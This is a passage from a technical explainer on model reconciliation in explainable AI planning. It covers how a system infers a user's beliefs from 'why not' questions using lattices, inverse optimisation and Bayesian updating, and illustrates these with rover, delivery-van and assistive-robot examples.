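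The order in which users learn things can also shape the lattice. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a robot that puts away groceries. It has to follow storage rules, such as keeping medicines in the medicine cabinet, and its arm can reach and grasp objects only in certain ways. Most people would understand the storage rules easily, but understanding the arm's limits takes some knowledge of robotics. The designer might therefore include only models in which a user who knows the arm's limits also knows the storage rules.

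For example, a planner's model might include one storage rule and one limit on the arm. If a user suggests putting the medicine on a kitchen shelf, she must not know the storage rule. She might still know the arm's limit if the lattice is complete, but the designer's lattice rules this out because everyone who knows the limit also knows the rule.

The designer's order also affects the choice of explanation. If a foil breaks the storage rule and also requires an impossible movement, the robot should normally mention the rule. To achieve this, Sreedharan and colleagues add the missing models back to the lattice but penalize fluents that come later in the order. The penalty for a fluent grows with the cost of the other fluents the user would have to learn with it to reach one of the designer's models. Adding the models back also lets the system use the greedy algorithm, which doesn't work directly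 on the designer's lattice.

### Using cost to infer what a user knows

The test for consistent models checks only whether the foil is valid, so it cannot show that the engineer knows about the charge. The system could also require the foil to be the cheapest plan in the user's model.

Suppose every action costs 1. In the engineer's two consistent models without the charge fluent, the direct route takes two actions and his foil takes three, so the cheapest-plan requirement lets the system rule out both models. That leaves his two models with the charge fluent, where the direct route fails and no plan is cheaper than his foil. The requirement rules out none of the operator's four consistent models, because the direct route is the cheapest plan in all of them.

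Knowing that the engineer understands the charge requirement helps the system predict the effect of its answer. Once he learns that the panels are off, the trip to the lander is the best plan left in his model, and the rover's choice makes sense to him. The new operator who had only heard about the solar cells would also accept that her foil fails. But the direct route would still look valid and better to her, so she would wonder why the rover goes to the lander.

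The stronger test takes more work because a plan that is optimal in a detailed model may not be optimal in an abstraction, as with the rover's own plan. Testing only the top of the lattice is therefore no longer enough, and the system may have to examine many models and find an optimal plan in each. It also has to assume that the user can find an optimal plan in her own model, which real users often can't.

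A weaker requirement is that the foil contains no step that the user could leave out. To test this, the system removes each step in turn and checks whether the rest of the foil still works. In the two models without the charge fluent, the engineer's plan works without the recharge, so the test rules them out and leaves the same two models as the stronger requirement. The weaker requirement assumes only that he would not include a step he thought was useless, not that he has compared his plan with every alternative.

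There may also be no candidate that meets both requirements. The operator who wanted to empty the compartment before sampling had two consistent models, but in both of them the compartment is already empty, so emptying it is a wasted step. She may have added the step as a precaution, or she may falsely believe that the compartment still holds yesterday's sample, which would give the step a purpose. Deleting fluents from the planner's model cannot produce a model that contains this false belief.

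## Recovering false beliefs, and why one foil fits many models

In their 2021 paper, Sreedharan and colleagues also consider users with false beliefs, such as an operator who thinks the compartment still holds yesterday's sample. They concede that these users' foils no longer accurately indicate how much they understand, but argue that their system can still refute the foils.

### Why the refutation survives and the estimate does not

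The extended method treats the user's model as an abstraction of a second detailed model, which has the same fluents as the planner's but may be wrong about the actions, the initial state or the goal. Since the user could be wrong about any fluent, the system has to consider all of them, not only those the designer thought the user might be missing.

The system refutes the direct route as before, by telling her everything in the planner's model about the charge. This replaces whatever she believed about the charge, so her foil fails at the sampling step no matter how many other things she is wrong about.

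The estimate of her model is less robust. Under the original assumption, a foil that fails on the charge shows that the user's model omits the charge. Without that assumption, she may know about the charge but be wrong about it. Any one of three edits to the planner's model would make the direct route valid.

| Edit to the planner's model | What the operator would believe |
|---|---|
| Remove the charge from the preconditions of sampling | The rover can take samples at any charge |
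| Make the charge sufficient in the initial state | The rover recharged this morning |
| Add the charge to the effects of driving to the rock | Driving charges the battery |

The answer about the charge corrects all three beliefs, so the system can give it without knowing which one she holds. But the beliefs lead to different behaviour later. An operator who thought the rover had recharged this morning may plan correctly tomorrow without help, while one who thinks that driving charges the battery might suggest a longer drive.

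Refuting the user's alternative is also less useful when the user holds false beliefs. When users were only missing details, the rover's own plan was valid in their models. But an operator who wrongly believes that the charger at the lander is broken may accept that the direct route fails and conclude that the rover's plan fails too.

Sreedharan and colleagues did not test this extension separately, because it uses the same search as their basic method. But in their experiments on invalid foils, they built each lattice from half of the predicates (the templates for fluents) in a planning domain. The extension needs all of them, so its search could take longer.

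### Changing the planner's model until the foil works

A system that doesn't have the user's model can run model reconciliation in reverse. It starts from the planner's model and searches for the smallest set of edits that makes the *foil* valid or optimal. If the user's model is close to the planner's, these edits are a reasonable guess at how the two differ.

According to *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026), researchers have mostly made such edits to a planner's actions to make an unsolvable task solvable, though some have done so to make a given plan optimal. The paper also notes that the usual term, model repair, implies that the original actions are faulty. But when a system uses the method to estimate a user's beliefs, the planner's model is presumably right and the edits introduce her errors.

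*LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) defines a repair problem that would suit foils. The repair must change a model written in PDDL, a standard language for planning models, so that every plan on one list is valid and every plan on a second list fails at a specified action, the first that cannot run. A system could put the user's foils on the first list and plans she has rejected on the second. For example, an operator who says "You can't reset at the lander, the charger is broken" has rejected the rover's plan and named the step where she expects it to fail.

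### Inverse optimisation

If a foil is valid but costs too much, the user may be wrong about the costs. Because costs are numbers, the system can use *inverse optimisation* to look for her error. Ordinary optimisation takes costs and constraints and finds the best decision. Inverse optimisation takes a decision and finds costs or constraints that would make it the best one. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, define the set of parameters θ that fit a decision *x* perfectly as

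Θ(*x*) = {θ : *x* is optimal under θ}.

When this set has many members, a common choice is the one closest to an earlier estimate. For a "why not" question, *x* is the foil, and the planner's own costs can serve as the earlier estimate.

*A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (Zimmermann and Frejinger, 2020) traces the version for routes to a 1992 paper by Burton and Toint. One of its applications was seismology. Earthquake waves take the fastest path through the Earth's crust, and researchers have only a rough estimate of how fast each part transmits them. They can look for the smallest change to the estimate that makes the observed paths the fastest. Zimmermann and Frejinger warn that infinitely many cost functions may fit the observations. Some are useless, such as the one that assigns every road a cost of zero, which makes every route optimal.

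Brandão, Coles and Magazzeni (2021), in *Explaining Path Plan Optimality*, use the method to answer the question "why is path A optimal, rather than B which I expected?". Their maps divide the ground into polygons, each labelled as easy or hard terrain. In most of their examples, a metre of hard terrain costs eight times as much as a metre of easy terrain. The user provides the path she expected, and the system finds the smallest number of labels that would have to change for it to be the shortest. Their faster algorithm works as follows:

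1. Find the shortest path on the current map and add it to a list of rivals.
2. Find the fewest label changes to the original map that make the user's path cost no more than any rival on the list.
3. Find the shortest path on the changed map. If it is the user's path, stop. Otherwise, return to step 1 with the changed map.

They tested this on a map of a campus in Barcelona with almost 5,000 locations. For ten questions, the algorithm took between 0.4 and 1.6 seconds. A version that solved each problem all at once took more than a minute. They also adapted the search from the original work on model reconciliation. The adapted search took 0.2 seconds when two labels had to change, 49 minutes for 14 labels, and more than an hour for 19 or more.

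Seven of the ten questions had more than one smallest solution. One had 22, each of which changed 37 labels.

Brandão and colleagues want to help people such as game designers, who may decide to change the real map. They do not claim that the changed map is what the user had in mind. They tested whether the explanations helped people understand a map, with 19 participants who had experience of planning algorithms. The participants guessed which of two paths was faster, then saw the right answer with an explanation, and repeated this for several pairs. The median share of correct guesses was 80% with one smallest solution, about 65% with all the smallest solutions, and also about 65% with only the difference in cost. Only 12 or 13 people saw each type of explanation, so the result is tentative. Brandão and colleagues suspect that too many solutions, up to 27 for one question, overwhelmed people.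 A system that estimates the user's beliefs could show one solution and keep the others for its own estimate.

### When the smallest change is an unlikely belief

Alsheeb and Brandão (2023), in *Towards Explainable Road Navigation Systems*, extend the method to driving routes in central London. Their system can change closures, one-way rules, congestion and speed limits. In one example, it explains that the user's route is not the fastest because Endell Street is closed and a section of Long Acre is one-way. A driver could easily have been unaware of both facts.

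The system also answers questions such as "why not through this point?", where any route through the point fits the foil. A simple approach takes the shortest such route and finds changes that would make it optimal. In one example, this required 11 changes, all to one-way rules. A wider search over other routes through the point found one that needed only four. The simple approach could answer 71 of 100 random questions that the wider search could answer.

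The four-change solution includes closing the Strand, a major road that was open. This is a correct explanation, since the route through the user's point would have been the fastest if the Strand had been closed and some one-way rules had not applied. But it is an odd estimate of her beliefs, because nothing in her question suggests that she thought the Strand was closed. The 11-change solution may be closer to what she believed. If she was thinking of a walk and forgot that the system plans for a car, that one mistake would account for all 11 changes. The number of changes depends on how the model divides up the facts, so it may not match the number of mistakes the user made.

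*Why Did My Robot Choose This Path?* applies similar methods to off-road vehicles. Alsheeb and Brandão leave open whether their explanations improve people's mental models of a map.

### A route with ten possible errors

A small example shows how many models can fit a single foil. A delivery van leaves a depot, and the planner has these driving times:

| Road | Minutes |
|---|---|
| *r*1, depot to mill | 4 |
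| *r*2, mill to market | 6 |
| *f*1, depot to bridge | 5 |
| *f*2, bridge to market | 7 |
| *k*, depot to school | 7 |
| *h*, bridge to school | 3 |

The planner sends the van to the market past the mill, which takes 10 minutes. The user asks why the van does not go over the bridge, which takes 12. For the bridge route to be at least as good in her model, her errors must favor it by at least two minutes in total. She could think that *r*1 or *r*2 is slower than it is, or that *f*1 or *f*2 is faster.

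An error of one minute on any road closes the gap by at most one minute, so her errors must add up to at least two minutes. In whole minutes, there are ten ways to reach exactly two. She could be wrong by two minutes about one of the four roads (four ways) or by one minute about each of two roads (six ways). If fractions of a minute count, there are infinitely many ways.

Suppose that, before she gets an answer, she also asks why the van takes *k* to the school, which takes 7 minutes, and not *f*1 and then *h*, which take 5 + 3 = 8. All ten models have the planner's times for *k* and *h*, so this second foil is optimal only in the four that lower *f*1 by at least one minute. In one of these, *f*1 is two minutes too low. In the other three, it is one minute too low and the user is also wrong by one minute about *r*1, *r*2 or *f*2.

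The second question helps because both foils use the road to the bridge. If it had been about a trip on entirely different roads, none of the ten models would have explained it. The system would have had to add a separate error and would have had no new evidence about the first error.

The four remaining models also depend on the assumption that her errors are as small as possible. If she thinks that *r*1 takes 6 minutes and *h* takes 2, both of her foils are also optimal, but her errors add up to three minutes, so a search for the smallest change would miss her model.

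### What selects among the remaining models

A system can reduce the number of candidates by choosing what to minimise. The choice makes a considerable difference in the van example. The first two rows use whole minutes.

| What the system minimises | After the first question | After both questions |
|---|---|---|
| Total error in minutes | Ten models | Four models |
| Number of roads she is wrong about, then total error | Four models, each with one road wrong by two minutes | One model, with *f*1 at 3 minutes |
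| Sum of the squared errors | One model, with four roads wrong by half a minute each | One model, with all six roads wrong |

Burton and Toint used squared distances, which give a single answer here even after one question. But the answer is unique because of the measure, not because of anything the user said. The user could be wrong by half a minute on each of four roads, but it seems at least as likely that they are wrong only about the bridge.

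The system can also keep several candidate models. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) does this for a different purpose, to fill gaps in a planning model using example plans. It searches models in order of how many changes they need and keeps a weighted set of those that pass its tests. One test requires every action in each example plan to be necessary, the same requirement that narrowed down the engineer's model.

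Bayes' rule gives the weights a precise meaning. If *M* is a candidate model and *B* is the foil, then

*P*(*M* | *B*) ∝ *P*(*B* | *M*) *P*(*M*).

The *prior*, *P*(*M*), is the probability that the user has model *M* before she asks anything. The *likelihood*, *P*(*B* | *M*), is the probability that a user with that model would name this foil. The system multiplies the two for each candidate and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

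The direct route is the best plan in all three edited models of the rover. As a foil, it rules out models in which it fails. But if an operator is equally likely to ask about it whichever of the three models she has, her question doesn't change their relative probabilities, so the system can rank them only by its prior. For example, if the system initially assigned twice the probability to her not knowing about the charge requirement as to her thinking the rover had recharged, that ratio would be the same after her question.

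The prior can come from what the user has had a chance to learn. *Why is My Route Different Today?* (2025) explains why the fastest route in current traffic differs from the fastest one without traffic. A system could use this comparison to estimate beliefs only if it assumed that the user knows the roads but not today's traffic. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) draws on the psychology of first-order false beliefs, which concerns understanding that someone else can be wrong about a fact. A household robot that moved a mug while its user was out of the room can reasonably expect her to be wrong about where the mug is.

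Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard (2023), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs*, tested a probabilistic model of this kind on three-player teams in a simulated search and rescue mission. Markers showed the state of the rooms, but one player in each team had a different key for reading them than the other two. The program tracked what the players saw and did over time, and inferred false beliefs significantly better than chance and about as well as human observers. This shows that such inferences can work, but the program had far more evidence than a single foil provides, and the researchers knew in advance what kind of mistake to look for.

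Giving all candidates the same prior still requires assumptions. If the ten whole-minute models of the van's roads are equally probable, the chance that the user underestimates *f*1 by at least a minute is 40%. If fractions of a minute are allowed and every way of dividing the two minutes among the four roads is equally probable, the chance is 12.5%.

### How an assumption of perfect rationality distorts the likelihood

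Basic inverse optimisation assumes that the user always names an optimal plan, so the foil has zero likelihood under every model in which it is not optimal. These include the planner's own model whenever the foil has a higher cost than the planner's plan, so the system can never conclude that the user knew all the facts but misjudged the total cost.

Zimmermann and Frejinger describe a second family of methods, which allow observed routes to deviate from the optimal one. Transport researchers typically use discrete choice models, which give each route a probability. In a common form, the logit model,

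*P*(*B* | *M*) = exp(−β *C*(*B*, *M*)) / Σ exp(−β *C*(π, *M*)),

where the sum runs over all the plans π that the user considers. The number β measures how reliably she prefers a cheaper plan. If β is zero, she picks at random, and as β grows, she comes closer to perfect rationality.

Suppose the user who asked about the bridge considers only the two routes to the market, and the system has three candidate models with the priors shown below.

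| User's model | Prior | Perfect rationality | Logit, β = 3 | Logit, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: the bridge route is 2 minutes slower | 60% | 0% | 2% | 35% |
| *f*1 is 1 minute too low: the bridge route is 1 minute slower | 30% | 0% | 22% | 40% |
| *f*1 is 2 minutes too low: the routes tie | 10% | 100% | 76% | 25% |

If the system assumes perfect rationality, the candidate that seemed least probable becomes certain after one question. If the user thought the bridge route was a minute slower and mentioned it because a minute hardly matters, the system has ruled out her real model. No later foil can restore it, because multiplying a probability of zero always gives zero.

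The logit model avoids this, but the system also has to estimate β, and it cannot tell from a single foil whether the user was careless or has false beliefs.

The smallest change is not necessarily the best estimate under either assumption. In all ten models of the van's roads, the two routes tie, so even a perfectly rational user would have been just as likely to expect the planner's route. If she thought that *f*1 took 2 minutes, an error of three minutes, she would clearly have preferred the bridge. The smallest change is a lower limit on a perfectly rational user's error, but other users' errors may be smaller.

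If the user never named a foil, the system has to guess it, which adds another source of error. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people who interpret a why-question may favour contrasts they can explain. A planner with the same tendency would mostly find mistakes it could already correct.

### Users whose model is not among the candidates

Sometimes a foil is not optimal in any model that the system considers. Brandão and colleagues found one such path, which no change of terrain labels could make the shortest. This can happen when a detour is too long or when easy and hard terrain cost almost the same. Their system can then suggest a similar path that it can explain and ask whether the user meant that one. This may help her understand the map, but a system meant to learn about her should also take the failure as evidence. She may be wrong about distances, which their method doesn't change,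 or she may want something other than the cheapest path.

A problem is harder to notice when a wrong candidate happens to fit. Suppose the user prefers the bridge because she thinks there is a toll at the mill, but the planner's model has no tolls. The system would conclude instead that she is wrong about driving times. Bayes' rule does not prevent this, because it divides all the probability among the available candidates. If only one fits, it gets 100%, however improbable it was before.

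One remedy is to reserve some of the prior for "none of these". Suppose this option has a prior of 5%, and a user whose model is outside the candidate set is equally likely to name any of 20 routes. The option's weight after the question is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. If the only candidate that fits has a prior of 0.1% and predicts the foil with certainty, its weight is 0.001. The system would then compute a chance of about 71% that the user's model is outside its set, so it would have good reason to ask her what she had in mind.

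A user may also think in terms that the planner does not have. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) calls this *vocabulary mismatch*. Its method is for systems whose internal models people cannot read, such as neural networks or simulators. The user supplies a list of concepts, and for each one the system trains a classifier that detects whether the concept applies in a given internal state.

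To explain why an action in the foil fails, the system searches for a precondition among these concepts. Suppose that an operator does not think about battery charge but describes the rover as "rested", "in daylight" or "near the lander", and that none of these applies when sampling fails. The search has three steps:

1. Start with all the concepts that are absent in the state where the action fails.
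2. Sample nearby states in which the action works, and cross off any concept that is absent in one of them. If the rover can take a sample at night, daylight is not a precondition.
3. If a concept remains, offer it as the explanation. If none remains, report that the list of concepts is incomplete.

If only "rested" remains, the system can tell her that the rover must be rested before it samples. If the system then finds a state in which the rover samples successfully without having rested, because it charged from its solar cells, her vocabulary is not enough to explain the failure.

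Since classifiers make mistakes, the full method gives each concept a probability instead of ruling it out immediately. This also guards against explanations that sound right to the user only because they use her own words. Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. For Sokoban, they collected the concepts from students who had tried the game. The search found the correct precondition or cost in every case. Its confidence was sometimes low (51% for one failed move) because the concept applied in so many states that finding it where the move worked was weak evidence.

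In a study using a version of Sokoban where players first had to turn on a switch, 23 students who received concept-based explanations took 44 seconds on average to finish. Another 25 students, who saw a picture with the relevant areas highlighted, took 134 seconds.

The method helps a system explain its own model in the user's terms, but it does not estimate what she believes. *Bridging the Gap* describes its explanations as a special case of model reconciliation in which the user's model is empty. A system could go further and build candidate models from her concepts, such as one in which the rover needs rest only after a long drive. It would still be limited to the distinctions its own states record. If the user thinks a rock is too fragile to sample, but the planner represents fragile and solid rocks identically, no classifier can learn the difference.

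## Answering the question and revising the estimate in dialogue

Once a system has estimated the user's model, it can decide what to tell her. It could correct everything that keeps her from seeing why the planner's plan is best, or only what makes her own alternative look good. The second answer is often shorter, but it is more likely to lead to another question.

### The smallest answer to a named foil

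Valmeekam and colleagues define the *minimally contrastive explanation* as the smallest set of corrections *E* for which

*C*(π′, *M*ᴴ + *E*) ≥ *C**(*M*ᴿ)

holds for every foil π′. Here *M*ᴴ + *E* is the user's model after the corrections, and *C**(*M*ᴿ) is the cost of the planner's optimal plan. An invalid foil has infinite cost, so it always satisfies the condition.

Suppose the Mars operator's model differs from the rover's in two statements. She does not know that sampling requires a charge above 75%, or that recharging from the solar cells requires active panels. The table shows the cost of three plans in her model after each possible correction, counting each action as 1.

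| Corrections | Direct route | Recharge at the rock | Rover's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Charge requirement | ∞ | 3 | 4 |
| Panel requirement | 2 | ∞ | 4 |
| Both | ∞ | ∞ | 4 |

If she asks about the direct route, the charge requirement alone is the minimally contrastive explanation. But even with that correction, the rover's plan is not the best one in her model, because recharging at the rock seems to save an action. A minimally complete explanation must also rule out that option, so it contains both corrections.

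After the shorter answer, she may well ask, "Then why not recharge at the rock?" In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues expect this kind of explanation to take several steps, with the user naming new foils along the way. The system could also infer from her second question that she does not know about the panels, which it would not have had the chance to find out if it had given her both facts at once.

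The book also describes a study in which participants had to explain to a teammate with a different map why a robot's route was optimal. When asked to give as little information as possible, most participants gave minimally complete explanations. But they could see both maps and did not have to answer a question about a particular alternative.

The definition compares the foil's cost in the user's model with the cost of the planner's plan in the *planner's* model. This matters when the user is wrong about the cost of the planner's plan. Suppose the delivery van's user thinks the road from the depot to the mill takes 7 minutes instead of 4. She then expects the planner's route to take 13 minutes and the bridge route 12. Since 12 is more than the planner's true cost of 10, the definition requires no correction to her model. This is enough only if she accepts the planner's figure of 10 minutes.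 The version in Sreedharan and colleagues' book compares both routes in the user's corrected model, so the explanation has to include the true time for the road to the mill.

### Searching for the corrections

Valmeekam and colleagues adapt the search for minimally complete explanations. They still try the smallest sets of corrections first, but for each set a planner checks only whether any plan that fits the foil still works. Their system requires the user's model in advance. They also assume that this model has the same initial state and goal as the planner's, so the system cannot represent an operator who wrongly thinks the rover recharged this morning.

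Running a planner at every step is slow, and the explanation for the fire chief's foil took 51 seconds. One proposed faster test uses a family of heuristics called *h*ᵐ, which check whether a goal is reachable by looking at no more than *m* fluents at a time. With *m* = 1, the test treats each fluent separately and ignores everything that actions delete. If the goal is unreachable even under these simplifications, no plan exists. If it is reachable, there may still be no plan, because two fluents may each be achievable but never together. A larger *m* catches more of these cases but takes longer. When *m* equals the number of fluents, the test is exact.

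The faster search first looks for corrections that make the foil fail the test with *m* = 1, and raises *m* only if it finds none. Any explanation it finds is correct, and it finds one whenever one exists, though not necessarily the shortest.

For example, an operator might ask why the rover does not collect a rock sample and a soil sample before returning to the base. Suppose she is unaware of three facts:

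- sampling requires a charge above 75%;
- recharging requires active panels;
- a sample fills the compartment, which the rover can empty only at the base.

The fact about the compartment is enough to refute her foil. But with *m* = 1, the test ignores deletions, so it treats the compartment as still empty after the first sample. The search instead finds that the foil fails once she knows about both the charge and the panels, so it gives her two corrections when one would have been enough.

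### When several user models remain

Suppose the operator makes exactly one of the three errors that would explain the direct route: being unaware of the charge requirement (60% likely), thinking the rover recharged this morning (30%) or thinking that driving charges the battery (10%). Telling her only about the requirement would have a 60% chance of refuting her foil. Adding the current charge would raise that chance to 90%, and adding that driving does not charge the battery would raise it to 100%.

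*Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) calls this figure the *robustness* of an explanation, which is the total probability of the user models in which the explanation works. An explanation with a robustness of 100% is *conformant*. In that paper, an explanation works if it makes the planner's plan optimal, but the same measure applies to refuting a foil.

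The conformant answer gives the operator three facts, although she already knows two of them. In a *conditional explanation*, the rover asks questions first so that it can leave out some of the facts she knows. It could ask what charge she expects it to have when it reaches the rock. If she says it will be low, she must be missing the requirement, and one correction is enough. If she expects a sufficient charge, two possible errors remain, and the rover has to correct both. After this one question, it would make an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 corrections instead of three.

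The wording of the question can affect the user's answer. In an example from the 2018 paper, a rescue robot asks its commander whether she is aware that a certain path has collapsed. If she says yes, the robot's plan is already optimal in every remaining model, so it has nothing to explain. But the question itself reveals the collapse, so she may say yes even if she hadn't known. Asking which paths she thinks are open would reveal less.

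Sreedharan and colleagues search for a good sequence of questions and corrections. An ordinary search would avoid the question about the path, because after a "no" the robot would still have to give the full explanation. They therefore give less weight to the reply that leaves more to explain. Suppose a question and a correction each count as 1, a "yes" leaves nothing to explain and a "no" leaves three corrections. Without the reduced weight, the total for asking is 1 + 0 + 3 = 4, which is worse than the total of 3 for giving the corrections straight away. If the reply that leaves more to explain counts for only 40%, as in their experiments, the total for asking is 1 + 0 + 1.2 = 2.2, so the robot asks.

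Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that using "why not" questions to keep explanations short exploits gaps in the user's knowledge, which one could regard as lying by omission. For example, the operator who wrongly thinks the rover has to reset every morning would keep that belief, because the rover's plan already makes sense to her. They point out that people also choose which reasons to mention.

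The rescue robot is unsure whether four statements belong in its commander's model, which gives 16 possible models. The method tests only two extremes. The most permissive model includes every uncertain statement that would help a plan and none that would hinder it. The strictest model does the opposite. If the robot's plan works in the strictest model and no plan is better in the most permissive one, it is optimal in all 16. With 16 models, this took 292 seconds, compared with 936 seconds for finding a separate explanation for each model.

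The same method can produce one explanation for several listeners by treating everything they disagree about as uncertain. This can make the explanation longer than any of them needs. If one listener thinks only the first half of a short cut is open and another thinks only the second half is, neither believes the whole short cut works. The most permissive model combines both beliefs, so the robot would have to explain why the short cut fails.

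Treating the statements as independent also loses some of the information in a foil. The direct route shows that the operator makes at least one of the three errors about the charge. If the system marks each error separately as possible, it allows eight combinations, including one with no errors, in which her foil would fail.

Sreedharan and colleagues tested both kinds of explanation on 15 planning problems with simulated users. The conformant explanations contained 56 corrections in total, 25 of which concerned statements the robot was unsure about. The conditional explanations contained 49 corrections but required 25 questions. Whether avoiding seven corrections is worth asking 25 questions depends on how much the questions bother people, which a test with simulated users can't measure. Oddly, in two rover problems the conditional method gave one correction without asking anything, while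 the conformant method gave two. A single correction that works without any questions is itself conformant, so the conformant search should have found it.

A system that has no candidate models can learn directly from users which explanations satisfy them. Sreedharan and colleagues' book proposes training a classifier to predict whether each step of a plan would make sense to someone who had been given a certain set of facts. The system then looks for the smallest set that makes every step acceptable. This method could produce good answers, but it would not reveal what users had believed.

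### How each answer changes the user's model

In a conversation, the system has to update its estimate twice each turn. First, the user's foil rules out some candidate models or makes them less likely. The system's answer then changes what the user believes, so the system has to apply the corrections in that answer to each remaining candidate.

In the operator's case, the full answer about the charge corrects all three possible errors. The system then has a better estimate of her current model, but it can no longer tell from her later foils which error led to her question. If it matters which error it was, for example for improving the training of new operators, the system should ask her before it answers.

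The second update also assumes that she adopts the stated corrections and changes nothing else. An experiment in *Human-Aware Belief Revision* (2024) casts doubt on this. Participants had inconsistent information and received an explanation for the inconsistency from a source they were told to trust. The explanations gave *disabling conditions*, which are circumstances that prevent something that would normally happen, such as the low charge that stops the rover from sampling. When participants described how they would revise their information, they changed more than one belief on average, even by a lenient count. Three further studies in *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (2025) also found that people preferred revisions guided by an explanation, even when these changed more than necessary.

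An operator who learns that the charge is too low for sampling might also conclude that photography needs a full battery, or that the battery is failing. After each answer, the system could allow for this by shifting some probability to models with related changes.

### Updating on trust and certainty

The user may also doubt the answer. Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024), in *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues*, propose a way to take this into account. Their system lists every combination of true and false statements that the user might believe, and starts by giving each one the same probability. Each argument *A*, whether from the system or the user, comes with a probability *p* that represents how likely the user thinks it is to be true. The system then updates the probability of each model *m*:

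- if *A* holds in *m*, *P*′(*m*) = *p* × *P*(*m*) / *P*(*A*);
- if it does not, *P*′(*m*) = (1 − *p*) × *P*(*m*) / (1 − *P*(*A*)).

*P*(*A*) is the total probability of the models in which the argument holds. After the update, the probabilities of these models sum to *p*, in the same proportions as before.

For the user's own arguments, the system takes *p* from her wording. "I am certain that" counts as 0.9, and "It's hard to say for sure" as 0.1. For the system's arguments, she rates her trust τ, and a formula from research on how people distort probabilities converts it to *p*:

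τ = *p*ᵞ / (*p*ᵞ + (1 − *p*)ᵞ)¹ᐟᵞ.

The closer γ is to 1, the smaller the distortion.

This example uses Tang and colleagues' numbers for a conversation about the rover. The rover argues that it cannot sample because its charge is low and a low charge rules out sampling. The operator gives this argument a trust of 0.6, which becomes a *p* of 0.62 if γ is 0.85. She then replies, with 90% certainty, that the charge is not low.

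| What the operator may believe | At the start | After the rover's argument | After her reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge low, sampling impossible | 25% | 62% | 8% |
| Charge low, sampling possible | 25% | 13% | 2% |
| Charge sufficient, sampling impossible | 25% | 13% | 45% |
| Charge sufficient, sampling possible | 25% | 13% | 45% |

After her reply, the two models with a sufficient charge have a total probability of 90%, which is the certainty she expressed. The system's earlier estimate of her belief about the charge doesn't affect this total. That is reasonable when she states what she thinks, but a foil is only indirect evidence of her beliefs. Two foils that both suggest an error about the bridge should be stronger evidence than one, so the system needs Bayes' rule to update its estimate from foils.

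Tang and colleagues tested their method with 143 participants, who discussed with an AI assistant whether a fictional venue suited a company event. In each round, participants rated their trust in the assistant's arguments, chose one of five counterarguments and ranked four views of the venue by how likely they seemed. The researchers compared these rankings with the ones their method predicted. In 55% of cases, the correlation was at least 0.75. Two rankings of four items correlate this strongly only if they are identical or differ only by a swap of two adjacent items, and a random ranking would meet this condition 17% of the time.

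The method therefore captured some of what participants thought, but its advantage over simpler versions was small. Without the trust formula it reached 50%, and two versions with a different update rule reached 46%. Tang and colleagues tried nine values of γ on the same participants, and 0.7 fitted best, so part of the advantage may come from choosing γ this way.

They mention a limitation that would also affect the rover. If the operator puts little trust in the rover's argument, the system cannot determine whether she doubts that the charge is low or that sampling needs more charge. The method also assumes that both sides use the same vocabulary and that all models are equally likely at first. *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (2025), which presents a version that adapts to individual users, keeps both assumptions. A planner could often start with better probabilities, for example ones based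 on a user's training.

### When the user corrects the robot

Most of these methods assume that any disagreement is the user's mistake. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024), for example, assigns probabilities to what the user may believe but treats the agent's own model as the truth. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (January 2026) describes a system in which the user can also correct the robot.

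The robot is a wheelchair-mounted arm for people with severe motor impairments. A user might ask, "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?" A language model picks out the action and the object, then searches in four steps for them in the robot's own models.

| Step | What the language model finds | What the user apparently got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search the objects the robot knows | The object is missing | She thought the robot knew this kind of object |
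| 2. Search the actions it can perform now | The action is available | Nothing, because the robot can do it |
| 3. Search the objects it has located | The object is missing | She thought the robot had located this object |
| 4. Search the actions it cannot perform now | The action lacks a precondition | She thought the robot could perform it now |
| | The action is not listed | She thought the robot had learned this action |

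The researchers describe this as predicting the difference between the user's model and the robot's, but the system does not check what else the user might believe. It finds the first obstacle in the robot's models and assumes that she was unaware of it. If she asked why the robot cannot cut a pineapple, an object it does not know, the answer would not mention that the robot has never learned to cut anything.

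The user can reject the explanation. If the robot says that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, she can reply, "But the drawer is actually closed!" The robot then changes its model. When the dispute is about a missing object, a model that can interpret images first looks for the object in the camera picture and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. When the dispute is about a precondition, the robot accepts the user's correction without checking it, so a mistaken user could introduce an error into the robot's model.

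The researchers tested the system on 40 situations, each run three times. In all 39 runs where the robot could not find an object, the system correctly explained why. It identified the missing precondition in 79% of 33 runs and suggested a correct fix in 78% of 48 runs. Many errors about preconditions came from unusual names in the robot's models, such as the product name "ikea_bagganas" for a kitchen cabinet. A short dictionary raised the accuracy for preconditions to 92%. A model that saw only the camera image and general information about the robot did worse on all three tasks.

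These figures measure how well the system finds obstacles in the robot's models, but not whether it identifies users' beliefs, because the researchers wrote the correct answers themselves and did not run a user study. The 40 situations covered only two of the five outcomes in the table, a missing object in step 3 and a missing precondition in step 4. The other three appeared only in a demonstration with the real robot.

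### Follow-up questions, acceptance and silence

A follow-up question can confirm part of the system's estimate. If the operator hears about the charge requirement and asks why the rover does not recharge at the rock, she has apparently accepted the requirement, since recharging would otherwise serve no purpose. She probably doesn't know that the panels are off. But her question does not show whether the requirement was new to her or she had known about it and overlooked it.

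Her acceptance of the answer also doesn't change the earlier 81% chance that a new operator did not know about the requirement, because an operator who had overlooked it would accept the answer just as readily as one who had never heard of it. A reply such as "Right, I forgot" would be evidence that she had known, although she might also say this to avoid looking ignorant.

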